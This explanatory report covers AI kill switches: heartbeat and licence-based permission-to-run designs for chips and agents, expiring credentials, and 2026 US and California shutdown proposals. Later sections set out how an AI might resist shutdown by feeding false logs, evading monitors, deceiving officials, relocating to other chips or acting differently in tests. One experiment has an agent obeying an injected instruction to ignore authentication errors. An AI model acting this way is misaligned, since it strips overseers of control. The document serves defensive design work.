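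An agent that loses its connection to the status server keeps running. If it is deleting old files and can still reach the file store, it goes on deleting them even after the operator sees a warning at 25 seconds. Other software may stop giving the agent new work, but that doesn't interrupt work it has already started.

In a permission-to-run link, an authority sends the heartbeat to the agent or chip. The timer must sit where the agent can't override it.

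| | Agent reports that it is alive | Authority renews permission |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent | An operator, regulator or other authority |
| Place of the timer | The monitoring server | The chip, or the services the agent uses |
| Result of silence | An alert | The chip halts, or the services refuse requests |

Status reports are still useful for finding faults. An agent can be running but stuck, so the draft lets heartbeats carry a progress counter. If the count stops rising, the server can mark the agent "stalled". Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send healthy-looking heartbeats indefinitely. An operator can mark such an agent "quarantined" and revoke the credential it uses to report, but this only ends the reports, and other software has to cut the agent off from its work.

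### An off-switch inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, applies renewed permission to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would work independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the piece of essential logic it controls does not work.
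2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce. The chip's owner would probably be the one to pass it to the authoriser, which might be a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
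5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits.
6. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic until it receives another valid licence.

The logic might add numbers or route data. It has to be something the chip can't compute correctly without.

Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in unknown places. A thief could keep stolen chips in a metal-walled room, which would block a stop command as effectively as a jammer. With the embedded off-switch, the same isolation would make new licences harder to obtain, and without them the chips would halt once they used up their allowance.

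The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, just as a random number in each request stops an attacker from replaying a button's heartbeats. Petrie puts the chance that a 128-bit nonce matches an earlier licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. But 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, would use only 3.65 trillion licences, so the chance is about ten times smaller.

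Having thousands of blocks makes the switch hard to remove. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100.

The same redundancy could cause false stops. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, and any failure spoils the chip's calculations. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1 per cent of chips would fail each year, or 1,000 in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects that chip designers can reduce the risk with methods they already use for other components.

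The authoriser's keys are another weak point. Anyone who stole them could license chips indefinitely, and destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

### Offline licensing in firmware

An earlier proposal would put the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) calls this offline licensing, because the chip checks a stored licence without contacting anyone. Each licence is for one chip, has an ID number and allows a certain number of clock cycles.

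At start-up, or when its allowance of cycles runs out, the chip searches its memory for a signed licence with a higher ID number than any it has used. It records that number so that the owner can't reuse the licence, then runs until the new allowance is used up. If it finds no valid licence, it does not compute.

The firmware version would be easier to defeat than thousands of separate blocks, because an attacker would only have to get past one check to unlock the chip. But it could be ready sooner. Petrie estimated that existing chips with the right security features could support it within a year, and inferred from public documents that the H100 has the essential features. A hardware version would take two to four years.

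The chip's protected memory limits how short the licences can be. Petrie suggests recording used licences in one-time fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses that used one per licence would run out in 50 days if each licence lasted 12 hours. To keep the chip working for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long.

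*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys licensing more broadly. It divides a licensing scheme into three parts: a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that counts the work done, and a throttling action that limits the chip once that amount is used up. The meter could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or elapsed time. The paper doesn't specify how much work each licence should allow.

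*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that throttles a chip to 1 per cent of its performance if it has no valid licence. At that rate, 100,000 unlicensed chips could still do roughly as much work as 1,000 licensed ones, so the scheme would slow down someone with many chips but not stop them.

### How long a licence should last

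The length of a licence serves as the timeout. Petrie doesn't fix a length for the embedded off-switch, but the assumption of two licences a day implies 12 hours each. If a regulator decides to stop a chip just after it receives a licence, the chip can run for another 12 hours, which is 86,400 times the half-second that IEC 62745 recommends for a wireless stop.

The same 12 hours limits how long the chip can work without contact. Any longer outage causes a false stop, and a shorter one can too if it begins when the licence has nearly run out. Storing six licences raises both the maximum stop delay and the longest outage the chip can work through to three days.

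| Permission held when contact ends | Maximum stop delay, and longest outage survived, at full speed | The same at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| One 12-hour licence | 12 hours | 2 days |
| Six 12-hour licences | 3 days | 12 days |
| Petrie's example firmware licence, 10¹⁵ cycles, on a 2 GHz chip | 5.8 days | 23 days |

Renewing early lets the chip survive longer outages without increasing the stop delay. If the chip requests a 12-hour licence only when the last one runs out, a one-hour outage at that moment will halt it. If it instead adds a one-hour licence every hour, up to a maximum of 12 hours, it has at least 11 hours left when an outage begins and still stops within 12. A wireless button sends several heartbeats per timeout for the same reason.

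However, more frequent renewal requires more signatures. With one-hour licences, a data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need a billion licences an hour, or about 278,000 signatures a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. With 12-hour licences, it would need about 23,000 a second.

The 12-hour maximum also has to be enforced, or owners could stockpile licences and keep their chips running long after the regulator stopped issuing them. For the firmware version, Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

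To cope with network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days and backup routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. Backup routes are better where practical, because they prevent false stops without delaying real ones.

The embedded blocks' allowance resets to zero when they lose power, so a brief power cut during a network outage would halt every affected chip, even if each had three days left. A chip with firmware licensing would lose only the licence in use and could start on the next stored one.

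### Counting operations instead of hours

Both of Petrie's designs measure the allowance in work done, so it lasts longer if the chip runs slowly. An embedded block counts only the operations it permits, so a chip that stayed powered but idle could keep its permission for months. An owner who expected a shutdown could save the allowance for later.

A count still limits how much computing the owner can do after the regulator's decision. If the regulator needs the chips off by a certain hour, the licence also needs an expiry time, and the chip needs a clock that its owner can't slow down or reset. *Resourced Authority* (2026) outlines a licence with both a budget and an expiry. An online authority signs the licence occasionally, and the chip enforces it offline.

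For a fast software agent, a count can be stricter than a time limit. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated agents that went on making requests after an authority had withdrawn their permission. The agents made 100 requests per time step:

| How the permission ends | Requests made after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| It expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| A cancellation message arrives after 5 steps | 500 |
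| It runs out after 50 requests | 50 |

If the agent ran ten times faster, the first two figures would grow tenfold and the third would stay at 50. But at 100 requests per step, the agent would have to renew its permission twice in every step. A slow agent could keep its permission for too long. If it made one request an hour, a 50-request permission would last two days.

Combining the two limits solves this. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines an agent's permission by a budget of actions but notes that a system could add a deadline, so the permission would end when either limit was reached.

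### Credentials that expire

A software agent usually needs a credential to use email, databases and other services. The credential is often a token, a digital pass that the agent presents with each request. If the issuer stops renewing it, the agent loses access when the token expires.

Okta, which sells identity-management software, offers a kill switch for AI agents that works partly this way. An administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and its authorisation server, and the agent can then get no new tokens. Its existing tokens stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. The switch is manual, so somebody first has to notice that the agent is misbehaving.

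Revoking a token works only if the revocation reaches the services that accept it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible when services check tokens entirely offline. Checking with the issuer slows every request and makes it depend on the network. One suggested remedy is a token that lasts about five minutes, after which the agent must refresh it. The stop delay is then at most about five minutes, but a longer outage at the issuer cuts off every agent.

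Permissions that could do more harm can also have shorter timeouts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes leases, which are temporary grants of extra permissions. An agent may hold read permission for up to 60 minutes but write permission for only 20. The issuer withdraws the permission when the lease ends, whether or not the agent cooperates.

Work that an agent has already handed over may continue after its permission expires. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a token may have been used to create another token or start a job that no longer checks the original. If an agent queues 1,000 payments and its token expires after ten have gone out, the other 990 will still go out unless the payment service checks the permission again before each one. Queued commands can similarly keep a robot moving after its link fails, so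 the final service in the chain needs to check the permission.

An agent without valid tokens can keep computing and using anything that doesn't require a token. Halting the program itself takes separate control over the computer it runs on.

### Heartbeats for groups of agents

An AI agent can start other agents, and these may carry on after an operator has shut down the first. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, built a prototype that makes the "child" agents' access depend on heartbeats from their "parent". With the recommended settings, it works like this:

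1. The parent signs a new heartbeat every 10 seconds and sends it to its children.
2. A child attaches a recent heartbeat when it proves its identity to a service.
3. The service checks the parent's signature with a stored public key, and the heartbeat's age with its own clock. It needs no connection to the parent.
4. If the heartbeat is more than three intervals old, the service refuses access.

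After the parent stops, its children lose access within 40 seconds, plus any error in the service's clock. Deochake contrasts this with the leases common in distributed computing, in which a client sends signals to a server and the server detects the client's failure. Here the parent sends signals to its children, and the service detects when the signals stop.

In one experiment, Deochake shut down the parent of five agents that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for almost another hour. With heartbeats set to limit the delay to 20 seconds, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

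In another test, an agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. It obeyed, but all ten of its attempts failed once the heartbeat had expired, because the check was outside the agent.

Deochake also simulated false stops, in which services refused legitimate agents because heartbeats were lost. With 10 per cent of heartbeats lost, services that accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old refused 1.11 per cent of attempts. Accepting heartbeats up to 30 seconds old cut this to 0.15 per cent.

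Even the lower figure is well above the 0.01 per cent expected if refusals required four independent losses in a row. Most of the gap probably comes from start-up, when a child that misses its first heartbeat has none to show. At 1 per cent loss, services refused some attempts even though no child had missed two heartbeats in a row.

The parent can reduce false stops further by issuing heartbeats for future intervals. In the simulation, a buffer of three cut refusals to 0.01 per cent. This does weaken safety, although Deochake says it doesn't, because children could keep using the advance heartbeats after the parent stopped. That would raise the maximum delay from 40 seconds to about 70. Replacing the parent's key would cancel the heartbeats sooner, but only if the services could receive notice of the change over the network.

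The heartbeats show only that the parent is running, so a misbehaving parent keeps renewing its children's permission until somebody notices and shuts it down. The permission at the top of the chain should therefore come from a person or a system that the agents can't control.

### What exists in late 2026

| System | What happens when renewal ends | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Status Protocol | Has no permission to renew; silence only raises an alert | Draft proposal, version 0.1 |
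| Petrie's embedded off-switch | The chip halts when its allowance runs out | Proposal |
| Petrie's firmware licensing | The chip halts when its licences run out | Proposal |
| Deochake's heartbeats | Services refuse the child agents | Working prototype |
| Okta's kill switch | Access ends as tokens expire, or sooner if revoked | Deployed |

The software versions are further along because they build on credentials that services already check. For chips, Ansari's April 2026 review rated embedded off-switches as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described hardware enforcement as mostly policy proposals.

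*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes offline licensing as one of the tools for pausing AI training. The US Chip Security Act would require location tracking for chips but not an off-switch. Lawmakers were still considering the bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

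The nearest commercial equivalent for chips is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use. Customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip, which shows that a manufacturer can sell hardware this way. But a customer who can pay for a feature has much less reason to attack the lock than someone whose smuggled chips are about to stop working.

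## Judging how far the machine design carries over to AI

If an AI system needs renewed permission to keep running, blocking the signal halts it instead of leaving it running beyond its operators' reach, much as losing the heartbeat halts a conveyor. The comparison is weaker when halting does harm, when one fault halts thousands of systems at once, or when the AI itself tries to keep running.

### Cutting the network

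If an operator disconnected a data centre to keep a regulator out, its chips would still halt once their licences ran out, as stolen chips would if a thief hid them.

If an AI can run only while an authority keeps renewing its permission, the authority also doesn't have to find every copy to shut it down. In Hall's September 2026 Scientific American article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says a local cut-off is probably trivial to build, since "you literally unplug a cable", but doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

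Even a local cut-off can fail. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut an AI system's electricity at short notice. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. Disconnecting a site from the network would mean compelling many private firms to act, and missing even one connection would be a problem. An authority that issues licences, by contrast, can stop signing them without knowing where the chips are or who supplies them.

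How quickly that works depends on the length of the licence. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip should stop unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Petrie's figures imply 12-hour licences, which are 720 times as long. With one-minute licences, a dangerous system could act for only about a minute after the messages stopped, but any network fault lasting more than a minute would also halt the whole data centre.

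A machine designer can work out the longest acceptable timeout from the stopping distance. AI has no accepted equivalent of this calculation, because the harm a system can do in a minute or a day depends on what it can access and how fast it works.

### What each backup adds to the stop delay

Petrie suggests longer licences, satellite links and couriers as remedies for a network failure, and these affect the stop delay differently. The table assumes the authority decides to stop the chips just after signing a licence.

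| Arrangement | Outage the chips can survive | Longest time from decision to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 12-hour licences over one network | Up to 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Three-day licences over one network | Up to 3 days | 3 days |
| 12-hour licences with a satellite backup | Any length, while the satellite link works | 12 hours |
| Two-day licences with a courier, one day each way | Any length, while the courier can travel | 3 days |

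The courier has to take the chips' nonces (random request numbers) to the authority and bring back signed licences. If the trip takes a day each way, a licence must last at least two days. A licence signed just before the authority decides to stop the chips will arrive a day later and then run for two more days, unless somebody intercepts the courier. The chips must also have two days of permission left when the network fails, or they will halt before the first courier returns. A site that relies on couriers as a backup therefore has a stop delay of at least two days even when its network is working.

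A satellite link adds no delay, but it has to carry a lot of data. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need a billion licences per renewal. At a typical 64 bytes per signature, that is 64 gigabytes, or about 12 megabits a second spread over 12 hours, which an ordinary satellite connection could manage. Renewing every minute would take about 8.5 gigabits a second, so a single message would have to renew a whole chip.

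An attacker could cut the cable and jam the satellite link too, but with hourly top-ups to a 12-hour maximum, they would have to block every route for at least 11 hours before any chip halted. By comparison, one second of jamming can stop a conveyor with a half-second timeout.

### What a halt interrupts

An AI system that halts can leave a job half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and its permission ends after 6,000. Each record is probably intact, because databases usually complete a single change in full or undo it, but that protection doesn't cover the move as a whole. Some customers' records are now in one database and some in the other, and staff who don't know this may update the wrong copy.

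The agent could instead copy everything first and switch to the new database in one step at the end. It should also record each step somewhere else, so that a person or an ordinary program can finish the job or undo it.

An expiring licence gives advance warning, unlike a wireless stop button whose signal is jammed. With an hour left, the software around the agent could refuse new jobs, finish or reverse the current one, and save its state. This resembles a category 1 stop, in which the drive slows the machine before power is cut. If the chip halts when the licence expires, without any of this preparation, the result is closer to a category 0 stop.

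The designer can then go through the system's tasks as one would go through a truck's operating situations:

| Task | Effect of a sudden halt | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Loses the work since the last saved copy | Save copies regularly |
| Answering a shop's customers | Customers wait | Pass enquiries to staff |
| Moving records between databases | Leaves records split between the two | Finish or undo the move before permission ends |
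| Picking out urgent scans in a hospital | Urgent cases wait in the ordinary queue | Keep enough staff to sort scans by hand |
| Blocking a cyberattack in progress | The attack may continue | Leave fixed blocking rules in force |

Halting the AI can stop being a safe state for the hospital even if nobody changes the AI. When the hospital installs the system, radiologists can still sort every scan themselves. If it later employs fewer radiologists because the AI does the sorting, the same halt delays urgent diagnoses. The hospital should therefore practise working without the system, and repeat the exercise whenever staffing changes.

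The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on shutting down large AI systems, addresses part of this problem. It would require officials writing the rules to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. But an earlier version can't run if the chips have halted, because it needs the same licences as the new one. The backup has to run on separately licensed chips or work without AI.

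### The case for running while disconnected

Some AI systems work in places where they routinely lose contact. *Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026), written for Google Cloud, argues that agents in vehicles, drones and industrial equipment need to keep working when they lose their connection. It recommends that such an agent use a large model in the cloud while it has enough bandwidth, then switch to a smaller model on the device, keeping the context of its task. Sensors running on coin-cell batteries would use tiny models for simple jobs such as spotting anomalies.

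Google makes the recommended models, but the argument is sound without them. A driverless vehicle that stopped wherever it lost coverage would endanger the traffic behind it.

Meyer and Larmanjat want to constrain the agent with fixed safety interlocks between the model and its tools, so that an attempt to move a robotic arm outside its permitted range trips a breaker and puts the agent in a safe state. An agent whose sensor stops transmitting should recognise that it has no data rather than invent some.

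They also want operators to be able to halt rogue agents in disconnected environments, but they don't explain how. A stop message can't reach a disconnected agent, so something on the device has to stop it. A timer can do that without detecting the dangerous action, which an interlock would have to do.

Separating the link to the cloud model from the link that carries permission removes much of the conflict, as separate links do for warehouse vehicles. An agent that loses the cloud model can carry on with the small one. If it loses the permission link, nobody can stop it remotely, so its permissions should shrink and eventually end. An agent at a pumping station might be allowed to keep the water pressure steady for a day, but lose permission to install software or contact other systems after ten minutes. Switching to the small model isn't enough by itself, because with the same access it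 can delete the same files.

### One service, thousands of halted systems

A jammer can only stop machines within radio range, but a failed licensing service could halt chips on several continents.

Suppose a million chips renew their permission to run every hour, which resets it to 12 hours, and the renewal service fails at noon. Every chip keeps working until 11 that evening, and all of them have halted by midnight. If each chip instead renewed only when its 12 hours ran out, at times spread evenly around the clock, some would halt at once and half would have halted by six. Hourly renewal gives engineers 11 hours to repair the service before any chip halts. Users won't notice the fault during those hours, so the first missed renewal should set off an alarm.

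Losing every copy of the signing keys would be worse than losing the service, because nobody could replace the public keys built into the chips. Besides backups, Petrie suggests storing the keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. Petrie proposes separate keys to limit the damage from theft, but they would also limit it if a key were lost. With ten equal batches, losing one key would disable a tenth of the chips.

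Petrie's other safeguard, requiring several parties to sign, protects against theft but can make a mass stop easier. If *k* of *n* parties must sign each licence, a thief needs *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties can halt every chip by refusing:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that halt every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Petrie mentions countries in an international agreement as possible authorisers, but treats how they would decide as outside the design. If all five had to sign, any government could halt its rivals' chips during an unrelated dispute by refusing to sign. That might be acceptable in a treaty meant to pause AI development, but it would be a poor way to license chips that run hospitals.

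A single authority could abuse the same power by withholding licences from a company it disliked. The House bill gives companies some protection against wrongful shutdown orders. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if officials don't decide within five days. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. But if officials never issue a licence, the company might have nothing to appeal, because there is no order. A law based on licences would need to treat an unexplained failure to renew as a decision and set a deadline for giving reasons.

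Even honest mistakes would weaken the scheme over time, because after a few mass false stops, owners would press for longer licences or exemptions, much as conveyor crews bypass an emergency stop that keeps tripping.

### An AI that works against its own stop

The designer of a haul truck has to consider faults, careless people and attackers outside the truck, but can assume that the truck itself won't try to keep the heartbeat signal going or look for another source of permission to run.

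Petrie's design is mainly meant to resist a secret, billion-dollar private project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious version of the threat model assumes a government with physical access to the chips. Petrie cites loss of control over AI as one reason for building an off-switch, but doesn't analyse how an AI system might try to defeat it.

There is already some evidence for that possibility. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators, and that tests show signs they may be able to evade monitoring. They add that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. A safety engineer would normally treat an unwilling developer, a compromised monitor and a divided group of officials as independent failures that are unlikely to happen together, but an AI acting to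 avoid shutdown would have reason to cause all three.

An adversarial AI makes stricter demands on the timer and the keys:

- **The timer** has to sit in hardware, or on a separate computer, where no program the AI runs can reset it, slow it down or change its limit. Damaging it should halt the system.
- **The keys** have to stay on machines that the AI can't reach, under the control of people or systems that don't take instructions from it.
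- **The decision to renew** has to rest on evidence that the AI didn't supply.

The decision to renew is the hardest part to protect. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that gains access to a few hundred organisations over several weeks while giving its operator false logs. If an authority relied on those logs for three weeks, it would renew a 12-hour licence 42 times, even with the timer and the keys working perfectly.

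A timer also controls only the hardware it belongs to. Petrie's licences authorise a chip, not the program running on it, so an agent that moved to another licensed data centre could keep running there. It could also use older chips that have no off-switch. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, which makes the possible sites smaller, more numerous and harder to find. They think cutting the power would probably fail if an agent could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people could detect it and order a shutdown. Chip licences would have the same weakness unless almost every chip capable of running the agent needed one. Expiring credentials, by contrast, can cut the agent off from protected services wherever it runs.

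Testing an emergency stop is also less conclusive for an AI than for a machine. A worker can press a conveyor's stop button at the start of a shift and reasonably expect it to work an hour later. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that models may operate differently in testing environments, so an AI that halts when asked during a drill might not do so in a real emergency. The more useful test is to withhold licences from some of the chips without warning and check that those chips halt regardless of what the AI does.

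### Who decides to stop an AI system

The American policy debate in 2026 has mostly been about shutdown orders, which work like a send-to-stop link. Congressmen Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, in the House on 23 July, and it was still in committee in mid-September. Lieu's office presents it as a way to keep AI from causing catastrophic harm. It would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

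Those companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents would include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

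California began its own effort after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), the September order gave experts two months to recommend changes to state law. One idea was a kill switch that an independent organisation would continually check for effectiveness.

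The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. Those listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include verified shutdown procedures at AI companies and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could use this power if a company refused to act, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down. These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

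Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names an official and lists the available measures, but it is much weaker on when a shutdown is justified. Its definition of loss of control includes cases outside testing where an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a shopping assistant that recommends the wrong product. The bill requires a proportionate response, which helps, but officials would still have to decide quickly what counts as proportionate. RAND likewise found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

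Colgan and colleagues object instead that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Both criticisms are fair, because a bill can name the person in charge without making clear when that person should act or providing a working switch.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes interventions that range from blocking one network address to disconnecting a whole data centre. Before ordering one, officials would also need to know where the incident started, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, but stopping an escaped agent may take several broader measures at once.

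A loss-of-contact stop can't be matched to a particular incident, because it triggers whenever the signal is lost and halts harmless systems along with dangerous ones. It is therefore a poor substitute for a targeted order and more useful as a backup when an order can't get through.

With renewed permission, someone still has to decide whether to sign each licence. At one renewal every 12 hours, that means 730 decisions a year for each site. Most authorities would let a program sign automatically. A valid licence would then show only that nobody had yet told the program to stop, and a reluctant official or company could still let a dangerous system run. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" towards using a kill switch, because a shutdown is costly.

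Slow reporting makes this worse. The House bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In that time, an authority that didn't know about the incident would renew a 12-hour licence 30 times. California's experts recommend cutting the state's 15-day limit for critical incidents to 48 hours, which would still allow four renewals. Shortening the licence to one minute would make little difference if the authority didn't hear about the problem for two days.

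### Lost contact in the 2026 proposals

The House bill contains no rule for what an AI system should do when the people responsible for it lose contact with it. California's two announcements don't mention one either.

| Proposal | What triggers the stop | When contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | A government order, or the company's own decision | Not specified |
| California's November recommendations, as announced | A state order, or the company's own decision | Not specified |
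| Nitzberg's signal to each chip | A missing message | The chip stops after about a minute |
| Petrie's licences | An allowance that runs out | The chip halts, after hours or days |
| Google Cloud's design | An interlock that detects a dangerous action | The agent continues on a smaller model |

Nitzberg's suggestion is the closest proposal in this debate to a permission-to-run link, but it was a remark in an interview and didn't specify a safe state or restart procedure. As the House bill stands, a company could probably comply with a send-to-stop link alone. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out a shutdown order, and the government would verify this by audit, remote data or inspection, but these checks wouldn't help if the order couldn't reach the system.

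IEC 62745 requires a machine to stop automatically when it stops receiving valid signals. The House bill would allow a similar rule for AI, because it would have the Department of Homeland Security write the detailed shutdown requirements and update them every year. The department could require each company to state how long its system may run without contact, what the system does when that time is up, and who may restart it. A hospital's system might hand over to staff after several hours. An agent with access to other companies' computers should probably lose that access within minutes.
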